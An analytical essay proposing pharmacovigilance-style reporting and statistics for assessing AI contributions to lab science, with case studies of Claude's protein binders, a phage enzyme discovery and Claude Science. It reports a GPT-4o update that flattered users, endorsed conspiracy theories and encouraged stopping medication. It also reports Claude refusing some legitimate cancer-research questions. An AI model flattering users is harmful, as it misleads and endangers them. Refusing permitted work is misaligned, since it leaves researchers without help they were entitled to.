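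The final categories matched for 79.4% of the pairs, but two people assigning categories at random, in the same proportions, would have matched about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and here it was 0.59. On the question about other causes, the scores matched for 85.4% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.27, because chance alone would have produced about 80%. Careful people can therefore easily disagree about whether something else caused the event, which is also the hardest question to answer about AI.

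### Asking these questions about AI

An account of AI success claims that a result is real and that it would not have been achieved without AI. Drug assessors spend most of their effort on the equivalent of the second claim, whether the drug caused the reported event, but assessors of AI need to check both.

Timing is easier to establish for AI than for drugs, since conversation logs and laboratory notebooks carry dates. An assessor should still check those dates, because a scientist who had an idea in March and discussed it with a model in April may sincerely remember the model as the source.

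Dechallenge has no good equivalent when a model has supplied an idea, because a scientist who stops using the model can't unlearn what it told her. The effect is permanent, like a birth defect caused by a drug. The test works only for continuing help. For example, a laboratory that uses a model to count colonies every week can stop using it for a month and see whether the error rate rises.

Rechallenge works better for AI than for drugs. An assessor can open a new session, supply the files the scientist had at the time, block access to anything published later and ask the same question. This harms nobody and costs little, so the assessor can repeat the test 20 times. If the crucial suggestion appears in, say, 18 of the 20 sessions, almost anyone who asked would have received it, whereas if it appears in only one, the scientist was lucky to get it.

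This kind of rechallenge tests only whether the model gives the same advice again. To find out whether the advice works, someone has to repeat the experiment, which may take months. The rechallenge also has to happen soon, while the model is still available. Once the result is public, testing a later model on the same problem is less informative, because the answer may be in that model's training data.

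The closest equivalent to a placebo is giving the same task to an older model, or to a scientist with only a search engine. A few attempts aren't enough. If an older model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. The assessor should also let someone adapt the prompt to the older model, or the comparison will favour the newer one.

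None of this fully establishes whether the scientist would have succeeded without AI. Active Site's trial of novices gives an idea of how often people who succeed with AI would have succeeded anyway. In cell culture, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and about 43 would have done so at the success rate of the group without AI. If AI caused that difference and never made anyone fail, about 10 of the 53 owed their success to it. Under the same assumptions, if a share p₁ of people succeed with AI and p₀ without it, the share of successes that depended on AI is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or about 20% here. All 53 could have truthfully described how the model helped them, but nobody could have identified which of them would have failed without it.

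A single account is much more convincing when p₀ is close to zero, which is the case if the scientist had already failed for a long time, other groups had failed to solve the problem, or the task normally takes far longer than she spent on it. An assessor should therefore ask what the scientist had tried before she used the model, and for how long.

Adding up the answers using Naranjo's points would be a mistake, because his group chose the weights for drug reactions and there is no evidence that they suit AI. New capabilities would also score lower on the question about earlier reports, though they are what a monitor most wants to find. It would be more honest to give a short written answer to each question, followed by a category like those of the WHO-UMC system.

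### Anthropic's protein binders

In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually complete account of an AI success in biology, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The task was to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein. Shanehsazzadeh gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview the target names, a prompt of about 16,000 words, a computing budget and one or two days. The models decided where on each target to bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign.

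One of the 16 targets clumped during testing and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs tested on the other 15, 354 (27%) bound. The models produced at least one binder for 14 of those 15 targets, though two of the 14 successes were marginal.

The evidence that these proteins bind is strong. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured binding by different procedures. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and did not tell either laboratory which model had produced a design or how the model had ranked it. The laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured, with a kappa of 0.71. Anthropic wrote the rule for combining their results after both had reported, but the choice of rule had little effect on the count, since Adaptyv's classification alone gives 336 binders, close to the combined total of 354.

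Anthropic's account is weaker on rechallenge, since Shanehsazzadeh ran nearly every combination of model, format and target only once. Results for the same target could differ widely. Several groups had reported no binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Opus 4.8 designed 12, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the more capable model overall, designed none in 60 attempts. This difference may be weak evidence about the models, because the campaigns used different design programs and eight of the 12 binders were variants of one structure. Depending on which campaign they saw, someone who had seen only one could have concluded that Claude can or can't design binders for TNFα.

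The evidence is weakest on whether the designs would have worked as well without Claude. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matched campaign with human experts, and none of the campaigns used an older model or the design programs on their own. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the post that accompanied the technical report, compares Claude's hit rates of 22% to 35% with a typical rate of 10% to 15% from a public database that covers many projects and targets. But Claude's rate was 80% on one target and zero on another, so a different mix of targets could produce a gap of that size without any difference in skill.

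Adaptyv's earlier design competitions offer a better comparison, because the same laboratory tested the entries with the same method. Claude's designs bound more often than the competitors' on four of the six targets that the competitions had covered, and about as often on the other two. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. However, the competitors included non-experts, and Anthropic's reading list for Claude contained results from four of the six competitions.

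The remaining two targets are a cleaner test. On one, 14 of Claude's 60 designs bound, compared with 6 of 100 entries, but the laboratory ran that test without controls. On the other, 1 of Claude's 30 designs bound, compared with 1 of 106 entries, which is no real difference.

The design programs also deserve part of the credit. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes one of the programs Claude used and reports hit rates of up to 63.5% in a campaign on 133 targets. In a separate automated project, nine of ten designs made with that program bound TREM2, the target on which Claude did best. In each of Claude's three campaigns on TREM2, nine or ten of the ten top-ranked designs bound it. Claude's ranking of its own designs was about as accurate as the computer-generated scores on which it was largely based.

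A simple script that ran the same programs and kept the highest-scoring designs might therefore have done nearly as well on the easier targets. It probably couldn't have handled the installation problems and many small decisions that Claude dealt with for up to 14 targets at once. But people wrote Claude's long prompt, about a third of which is scientific guidance, and they refined the rest over several test campaigns. The result shows what Claude can do with expert instructions, and a user with a two-line prompt might get much less.

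In the post, Anthropic writes that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". Shanehsazzadeh explicitly does not claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would get with the same tools and budget. The evidence supports this more cautious wording.

Nobody tested whether any of the binders has a biological effect, and a protein can attach to its target without blocking or activating it. Nobody has determined the structure of any of these proteins attached to its target either. The right entry in a capability report would be "designed proteins that bind", since the results don't show that Claude designed a working drug. Adaptyv adds that Anthropic picked the targets, most of them well studied, from Adaptyv's earlier competitions and benchmark, so the 27% hit rate may not carry over to less-studied proteins.

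Even so, the account shows that an AI system working from written instructions can go from the name of a protein to designs that bind it. Because Anthropic reported every design, including the failures, the account also gives a hit rate for this setup, which anecdotes usually don't.

In a smaller case from the same post, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one chemical sample, and the model returned its analysis of two kinds of data in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. Anthropic estimates that a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for such an analysis. But this laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for the first kind of data, and its finished report arrived four days after the first measurement because of other work. Claude therefore saved four days compared with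 the laboratory's report, half an hour compared with Anthropic's estimate, and no time compared with the recorded hands-on processing.

### The repeats next to a viral enzyme

A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a method for editing genes.

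Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. The figure of about 950 agents comes from this session count. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was looking through the DNA sequence next to an odd enzyme when it noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before writing up the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they resembled those of any known system and looked for earlier papers about them.

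The claim that Claude noticed the pattern is well supported. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues base it on the session transcripts, which record the order of events. They also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the observation to those signals. This is a little like finding the drug in the patient's blood, though doctors rarely see a drug's mechanism so directly.

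There is much less evidence about the biology. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. It would be surprising if the virus made so much of something useless. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. According to Anthropic, the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study this system, but it doesn't show that this one can do the same. The system lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR repeats.

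Some biologists reacted angrily. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, a Japanese translation of "When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?" (2026), quotes a biologist who argued in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. The magazine adds that the agents found a new pattern around a known kind of enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. An AI-written summary attached to the article also mentions criticism that earlier research existed and that Anthropic had exaggerated, but gives no details. The dispute was still in the news on October 8, when Hunt (2026) covered it in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

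The critics are right that most of the work is still to come. Biologists published the first CRISPR repeats in 1987 but didn't turn the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place until 2012. But spotting a strange repeat is easy only for an expert who happens to be looking at the right stretch of DNA. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search software finds only features that someone specified in advance, and that the databases are too large for experts to inspect by hand. Agents that can do some of this searching would be useful even if they did only the easy part.

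Anthropic had conceded the main point about the system's function from the start by announcing that it didn't know what the system does. It later made small changes to the announcement. By October 7, it had removed "with CRISPR-like repeats" from the browser title but not from the headline, and the page's short description said the function was still unknown. The edits may have been routine or a response to the critics, but they don't amount to a retraction.

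Several checks on Claude's contribution would need no laboratory. Someone could run an ordinary repeat-finding program on the same DNA, or give the whole search to an older model. Repeating the search with Mythos 5 would show how often the agents find the same system. It would also help to know what became of the other 18 reports. If most described something real and new, the method is productive, but if this was the only one worth announcing, the human reviewers did much of the selecting.

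Claude's role in finding the pattern is at least "probable" in WHO-UMC terms. The suggestion that the finding is comparable to CRISPR in importance is "conditional", because the experiments that could support it are possible but nobody has reported them yet.

### Scientists' accounts of Claude Science

Scientists outside Anthropic have given more modest accounts of Claude Science, the research software the company released on June 30, 2026. Mackenzie interviewed three of them for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, including two to whom Anthropic had given early access. All three planned to keep using the software, and they also described what went wrong, which Anthropic's own pages do less often.

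Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, used the software to search obscure databases and suggest further analyses. "Very often it'll get my top three that I'm thinking of," he told Mackenzie, and it would then add a couple he hadn't thought of. He would have had the top three ideas anyway, so the software mostly saves him time on those. Only the additional suggestions could improve the quality of his ideas. Francis said that not all suggestions are fruitful, but that the software helps his team work through the dead ends much faster.

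He also reported that Claude's safeguards against biological weapons led it to refuse some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours. A model may be able to answer a question that it refuses, so a report of failure should distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used the software mainly to write literature reviews. It was much faster than a person and recorded where each fact came from, but it made occasional mistakes and couldn't read papers behind paywalls. He thought people were still better at connecting distant ideas and judging the quality of a study. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked that it showed each step and the code behind it. An assessor can also use this record to see what the model did and when.

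None of the three described an experiment that succeeded because of the software. They mostly reported computer work, whose output they could check within hours or days. Their accounts are good evidence that Claude Science saves some scientists time on analysis and reading, but they aren't yet evidence about its effect on wet-lab work. There are also only three accounts, and at least two came from people interested enough in AI to test an unreleased product.

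Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, has a more striking story. It quotes a user whose team had struggled "for the better part of a year" with a problem in its RNA data. Claude Science "immediately found a laboratory virus contaminant". The team's long struggle makes this more persuasive than most testimonials, because it suggests that the team was unlikely to find the contaminant in the following week without help. But Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, so we can't tell from this one how often such things happen.

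Another possible explanation is that nobody on the team had run a standard check for contamination, in which case a colleague with a checklist could have found the virus in an afternoon. If the team still has the data, it could test this with little effort by giving the same files to an older model, a standard screening program and a colleague who hasn't heard the answer. If any samples remain, a laboratory test for the virus would also show whether Claude was right.

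## What a useful report contains and who files it

Many open questions about these AI successes, such as what the scientist had already tried and which model version she used, are easy to answer on the day but hard a year later. Drug monitors face the same difficulty, so they ask every reporter for a few basic facts at the start and follow up for the rest.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a database

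In the United States, a doctor who suspects that a new drug has damaged a patient's liver can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its MedWatch programme, or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. In many other countries, the doctor would report to a national monitoring centre. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes how these centres review the reports and send them to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which adds them to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database.

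A company can submit a case to a regulator only if the case has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspect medicine, and at least one adverse event or other observation. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) lists these four elements. The guideline is an international standard that took effect in the European Union in March 2026.

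The requirement that the patient and reporter be identifiable is easy to meet. "Identifiable" means only that the person exists, so the patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can stay anonymous if the company knows that she is real. But "twenty patients developed a rash" is not a case, because nobody can connect the rash to a particular patient. A forum username isn't enough either. If the reporter heard about the event secondhand, the company should try to confirm that the patient and a first-hand source exist.

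The company must keep the reporter's own words without adding guesses, though it can record its own assessment separately. Someone then codes the event using the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary with five levels, from very specific terms to 27 broad classes. For example, "feeling queasy" goes under the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to progressively wider groups up to gastrointestinal disorders. An analyst can then count cases of nausea without thinking of every way patients might describe it.

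A vocabulary can only cover what its editors know about. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) explains that MedDRA normally changes twice a year, in March and September. The release of March 1, 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so the organisation that maintains MedDRA, where all three authors work, issued a special release in April with 68 new terms. Because reports keep the original wording, analysts can recode older cases with them.

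The same liver injury may enter the database more than once. The patient and the doctor may both report it, the doctor may tell both the company and the regulator, or several companies may each report it after finding it in the same journal article. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre searches for such duplicates with software that compares reports in pairs. Two reports that share an unusual detail, such as a rarely used drug, are more likely to describe the same case than two that both mention paracetamol.

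Duplicate reports are hard to detect. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested a new version of the centre's software. Of the pairs of drug reports it flagged, 54% were real duplicates, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. It did better on vaccine reports, where 92% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates and it found 80% to 85% of the known ones. Some reports contain too little information for anyone to tell whether they describe the same patient. Limits on data sharing make the problem worse, and the new version can't compare patients' initials because VigiBase no longer has them.

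Finally, someone follows up with the doctor to ask whether the patient drank heavily or took other medicines, whether she was tested for hepatitis, and whether her liver recovered after she stopped taking the drug. The European Medicines Agency's guideline gives priority to cases that are both serious and unexpected, and encourages companies to use a form with specific questions, preferably at the time of the first report. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre scores how complete a report is, starting at 1 and lowering the score for each missing item, such as the time between the first dose and the event. A complete report can still be wrong about the cause, but it gives an assessor information for judging it.

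### FAERS, VAERS and VigiBase

The figures in this table come from Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*.

| Database | What it holds | Who may report | Reports at end of 2025 | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) | Suspected side effects of medicines, medication errors and some complaints about quality | Patients, carers, health professionals and manufacturers | 26.3 million | 20.3 million |
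| VAERS (Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System) | Health problems after vaccination in the United States | Anyone, including manufacturers | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| VigiBase | Reports on medicines and vaccines from about 160 countries | National centres, which pass on reports from doctors, patients and companies | 42.4 million | 39.5 million |

On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved FAERS data to a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS also displays data from VAERS, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA used to handle about six million reports a year in seven separate databases and publish new ones quarterly, but AEMS publishes them in real time.

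VigiBase contains more than half of the reports in each of the two American databases. After duplicates within each database are removed, FAERS and VigiBase have 59.8 million reports in total, but 11.1 million of these appear in both, so there are about 49 million separate reports. A change in what a database publishes can also mislead people. In May 2025 VAERS began to release secondary reports, in which another source describes a case that is already in the database. This made the public files larger without adding any new events.

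The channel also affects who reports. Among FAERS reports that name a type of reporter, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, consumers filed 53.4% and physicians 25.0%. In Japan's national database, which relies mainly on health professionals, consumers filed 7.4% and physicians 70.5%. Designers of a reporting system for AI would also have to choose a channel. A button in a chat window would probably bring in many short reports from casual users, whereas a form that laboratory managers hand out would bring in fewer reports, but from people who know whether the experiment worked.

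### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for AI and cites VAERS as a model. In this proposal, the evaluated system is the AI product that people report on, the affected population is everyone entitled to report, and the mechanism administrator is the organisation that collects the reports.

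In this system, individuals report specific experiences with the product to an administrator. The administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the product behaves, and acts if the combined reports meet some condition. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' reports on a program that writes up their appointments, find that it often makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, and then warn its staff and tell the developer.

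The hospital in this example is a second-party administrator, an organisation that uses the product but didn't make it. A first-party administrator is the developer, such as OpenAI collecting reports about ChatGPT. The developer knows exactly when it changed the model and can fix problems directly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them to itself. A third-party administrator, such as a charity or a government agency, can bring legal or public pressure. But it knows little beyond what the reports contain, and if it depends on grants, it may not last.

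For laboratory science, the easiest place to start seems to be a research institute that collects reports from its own groups, because its staff can ask colleagues in person whether the experiment worked. A single institute would have too few cases to find anything rare, so several would have to pool their reports in a common format.

Dai and colleagues distinguish their proposal from existing AI incident databases, which mostly collect news events about any AI system, such as a police force using facial recognition against the rules. Counting such events by type and severity reveals little about how a particular model behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use for AI that meets their definition.

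They also distinguish it from flaw disclosure, in which people report faults in an AI system so that the developer can fix them. Longpre and colleagues (2025) set out a workflow and a standard worksheet for this, and Dai and colleagues would reuse much of it. But flaw disclosure usually deals with each fault separately, as when a bug bounty pays people for individual faults. If forty chemists each report that a model misjudged one reaction, the developer could correct forty answers without noticing that all the reactions involved the same solvent.

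The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed its complaints process around individual replies rather than a search for patterns. It forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the database.

### The flattery that users noticed

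In one well-known case, users exposed an AI problem without any reporting system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain that it flattered them. It agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's tests had not prevented the release, but the company withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began.

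Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter filled the role of an administrator, because likes and reposts pushed similar complaints to the top and showed that many people had the same problem. It also helped that flattery affected nearly everyone, appeared at once and made funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Newspapers and magazines covered these cases, but OpenAI made no comparable public correction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was probably harder to fix, but they suspect that individual stories on Reddit also put less pressure on the company than a wave of similar tweets.

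Most laboratory problems would get little attention on social media. If a model recommends the wrong storage temperature for one family of enzymes, perhaps thirty groups in the world will lose a few weeks of work, and most will think the enzyme was faulty. The advice looks sensible in a screenshot, and the conversation is months old by the time anyone suspects the model. Some successes do spread, but they are the most surprising ones, and many of them later turn out to be wrong.

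### The fields of a capability report

The four elements of a drug report apply quite well to a capability report, which needs a real person with first-hand knowledge, a specific task, an identified model and something that happened. "AI has transformed our laboratory" is too vague to qualify, just as "twenty patients developed a rash" would be in a drug report. The remaining fields can be filled in at follow-up, but the form should include them from the start.

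Along with the model's name, the report should give the exact version or the date of use, because developers change models without renaming them. It should also list the tools the model had, such as web search, design software or control of a robot. The instructions matter too, as the long prompt behind Anthropic's protein binders showed.

The report should describe the user's experience with the method in question, because a professor of immunology may be a beginner at growing crystals. An entry such as "six years of cell culture, first attempt with this cell type" is more informative than a job title.

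The reporter should state in her own words what she wanted to achieve, and an assessor can code the task afterwards. She should also say whether it was real work or a test of the model. During the flattery episode, some users posted absurd replies they had deliberately provoked, and people will do the same with laboratory questions. Tests are welcome but should be counted separately from ordinary use.

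The alternatives field should record what the scientist had already tried, for how long, and what else she could have used, such as a handbook, an older model or a colleague's advice. Reporters are more likely to leave this field blank than any other, and a blank here will hinder assessors the most.

The outcome field should record separately what the model advised, what the user did and what happened in the experiment. It also has to cover advice that didn't work and bad advice that the scientist spotted in time, with a separate category for refusals. Drug monitors likewise record cases in which a medicine had no effect, and some countries want reports of medication errors that someone caught before the patient took anything.

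The entry should then state who checked the result, when, and how. Four categories would be enough to begin with: "not yet tested", "worked once", "worked again next to a control", and "another laboratory reproduced it". The reporter should also set a date for updating the entry, based on how long the experiment takes. If that date passes without an update, the database should show the outcome as unknown.

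Assessors would also benefit from seeing the conversation log and knowing about any financial connection between the reporter and the developer. A form with all these fields would be long, and long forms are one reason people don't report. The software could fill in the version, tools and dates automatically, so that the first report takes a few minutes.

### A camellia example

The following report is invented. A plant biologist is trying to grow camellias from shoot tips in jars of nutrient jelly, but most of the tips turn brown and die. She asks a model for help.

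| Field | January 12, 2026 | Update on July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Plant biologist at a university, no connection to the developer | Unchanged |
| Model and tools | "Model A", version of January 5, with web search | The developer withdrew this version in May |
| User's expertise | Six years of plant tissue culture, first year with camellias | Unchanged |
| Task | Real work: keep shoot tips alive for six weeks | Unchanged |
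| Alternatives | Two other recipes for the jelly, tried over four months; no colleague consulted | A standard handbook lists the same remedy among five |
| Model's advice | Move the tips to fresh jelly every three days for the first two weeks | In February, 14 of 20 new sessions gave the same advice |
| Outcome | None yet; 12 of the last 60 tips survived | First batch: 33 of 60 survived. Side by side: 31 of 60 with the new schedule, 24 of 60 with the old one |
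| Check | Not yet tested | In June, a student counted survivors without knowing which schedule each jar had followed |
| Next update | July 13, 2026 | January 2027, after a second laboratory has tried it |

On the first day, the entry shows only that the model gave advice. If the biologist had blogged about her first batch in March, she could truthfully have reported that survival rose from 20% to 55%, but that batch came from younger plants than the earlier ones. When she compared the two schedules using shoot tips from the same plants, 52% survived on the new schedule and 40% on the old one. If the schedules were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

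The old schedule also did twice as well on the younger plants as it had before, so more than half of the gain she saw in March probably had nothing to do with the model. The advice may still be useful, since the trial was too small to rule that out. But the handbook contained the same remedy, so even a clear success would have been weak evidence of uplift over a book. The update should be filed alongside the original entry, not replace it, because the difference between them shows how far first impressions can mislead.

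The February sessions came just in time, since the developer withdrew the model in May, a month before the final result.

### Trade secrets, unpublished results and names

Camellias are an easy case because the work isn't confidential. A drug company may not want to reveal which protein it is working on, or even which disease. It could describe the task more broadly, as "improved the yield of a purified protein", much as MedDRA groups specific terms under general ones. The public would then learn that the model can help with this kind of work. But an assessor couldn't judge whether the problem was hard, since some proteins are much easier to purify than others. One solution is for an independent assessor to read the full record under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the verdict.

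An academic with an unpublished result mainly needs her report to stay private for a while. She may fear that a competitor will publish first, and an early public description could prevent her from getting a patent, since in many countries an invention must still be new when the inventor applies. The monitoring body could keep her entry closed until an agreed date. She could also file a digital fingerprint, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the file containing her notebook and conversation log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the file, but it would no longer match if she changed a single character. When she publishes, she can release the file and prove that she hasn't changed it since she filed the fingerprint, although this doesn't prove that the notebook is accurate.

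Some people will report only if nobody learns their names. A student may have wasted expensive material on bad advice, or used a model that her institute doesn't allow. The rule for drug reports is a good compromise here. The monitoring body knows that the reporter is a real person, but the public never learns who she is. In a small field, removing the name may not be enough. If only two groups study a certain beetle, a report about that beetle identifies the laboratory.

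Complete anonymity has serious drawbacks in a field where feedback is slow, because the monitoring body can't ask follow-up questions and nobody updates the report when later results arrive. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's experience also suggests that the less each report contains, the harder duplicates are to find, and AI successes will produce many duplicates. For example, a company post, a technical paper and several news articles all describe the same discovery of a viral enzyme system by Claude's agents. A case number with a password would solve part of the problem by letting an anonymous reporter return and add her results.

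### When the report itself is dangerous

Publishing every report in real time, as the FDA now does for drugs, would be a mistake for AI models. If a model helped a beginner through a difficult step in growing a virus, the report may contain the instructions that worked. Even if it doesn't, a would-be attacker could learn from it which model to use and which obstacle that model removes.

Drug databases differ in how much they let outsiders see. According to *SurVigilance* (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025), anyone can download the individual reports in FAERS and VAERS, with the patients' identities removed. Australia and New Zealand show some details of each report. The public version of VigiBase mostly gives totals for each drug, as do the Dutch and Danish databases. These examples show that a monitoring body can collect detailed reports and publish much less, but they are only a partial precedent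 because a list of side effects doesn't teach anyone how to cause harm.

A database of capability reports could show different parts of the same report to different readers. For the virus report, the public might see only that the database had one unconfirmed report of a novice succeeding at a task in the life sciences. Approved researchers could also see the model, the general type of task, the user's experience and how someone had checked the result. Only the developer, the responsible government agency and a small group of biosecurity specialists could read the conversation and the laboratory methods.

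The sorting has to start before the reporter types anything sensitive. The form could open with a question about the field of work and route anyone working with dangerous organisms or toxic chemicals to a separate, secure channel. It could also include an instruction to leave out the procedure, which a specialist can request later if the case seems important. New reports in these fields should stay at the most restricted level until someone has reviewed them.

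Public totals can also reveal dangerous information. If the count of successful virology reports for one model jumps from two to fifteen in a month, people who intend harm can see which model to use. The database could combine small categories or delay publishing those figures. It should also avoid storing all the dangerous conversations in one place, where a single break-in would expose them. The laboratory or the developer could keep the original log, and the database would need only the log's digital fingerprint and a contact.

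Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the camellia example, anyone who knows plants could have pointed out that the younger shoot tips might explain the result, but a restricted report might have only five readers, none of whom has done that kind of experiment. Developers might call a report hazardous because it is embarrassing. An outside body should therefore decide who can read a report, explain its decision to the reporter and set a date to review it, since a method that is sensitive in 2026 may be in textbooks a few years later.

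## Finding a pattern in many weak reports

Reports from twelve laboratories that a model rescued a failing experiment are harder to dismiss than a single report, but only if twelve is an unusually high number. Drug safety monitors have been judging whether such counts are unusually high for decades, and their basic method uses only a table of four numbers.

### Shares instead of rates

To turn a count of reports into a rate, a monitor needs a denominator, which is the number of people who took the drug or, for AI, the number of tasks people attempted with the model. Five hundred reports of headache could come from ten thousand patients or from ten million. A report database doesn't contain the denominator, because people rarely report that a medicine caused no trouble. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) add in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*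 that the database also has no entries for people who took no drug, so there is no natural comparison group.

Monitors therefore check whether headaches make up a larger share of this drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. They call a larger share disproportionality. A bestselling drug that attracts ten times as many reports of every kind doesn't stand out on this measure, because each kind's share stays the same.

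In the following invented example, a "confirmed rescue" is a stalled experiment that worked after a scientist followed a model's advice, and worked again when repeated alongside a control.

| | Confirmed rescue | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 (a) | 188 (b) | 200 |
| All other models | 20 (c) | 980 (d) | 1,000 |
| Total | 32 | 1,168 | 1,200 |

Rescues make up 6% of the reports on Model X and 2% of the reports on other models. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, which is 3.0 here. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the PRR on the British database of suspected drug reactions in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. The reporting odds ratio instead divides the odds for Model X (12/188) by the odds for other models (20/980), which gives 3.13. The two measures are close whenever the event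 is a small part of all reports. According to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the PRR and the Dutch monitoring centre uses the odds ratio.

A third measure, the information component, compares Model X's number of rescues with the number it would have if it were an average model. Model X has 200 of the 1,200 reports, so its proportional share of the 32 rescues is 200 × 32 / 1,200, or 5.33. It has 12, which is 2.25 times as many. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the average includes Model X's own rescues. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio after 0.5 is added to both counts. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses this formula. A value of 0 means the count is as expected, and each additional unit means the ratio doubles.

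| Measure | Formula | Value | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Reporting odds ratio | (a/b) / (c/d) | 3.13 | 1.5 |
| Information component | log₂[(a+0.5) / (E+0.5)], where E is the expected count | 1.10 | 0.12 |

The lower limits matter more than the point estimates. For the PRR, the 95% interval runs from exp(ln PRR − 1.96s) to exp(ln PRR + 1.96s), where s is the square root of 1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d). Here the interval is 1.5 to 6.0, so the true ratio could be modest or very large. The lower limit of the information component is barely above 0.

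### What it means to pass the screen

Evans and colleagues proposed three minimum conditions for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we would expect if the model made no difference. With a correction for small counts, it is N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² divided by the product of the two row totals and the two column totals, where N is the total number of reports. For Model X, it is about 8.8. If the model made no difference, a value of 4 or more would occur about one time in 20, and a value of 8.8 or more about three times in 1,000.

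Model X therefore passes. Someone should read the twelve reports, contact the scientists and ask what they had tried before. Nobody knows how many people used each model or how many rescues went unreported, so the result does not mean that Model X makes a rescue three times as likely, or that 6% of its users can expect one. The pattern could also arise because experienced laboratories prefer Model X, or because its developer asks customers for success stories. *Disproportionality analyses of acoltremon*, a 2026 study of an eye medicine, likewise treats such results as useful for generating hypotheses but unable to establish causality.

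The signal is also fragile. If four of the twelve reports were duplicates, Model X would have 8 rescues in 196 reports. The PRR would still be 2.04, but chi-squared would fall to 2.3 and Model X would fail the screen. A monitor should check for duplicates before doing anything more elaborate.

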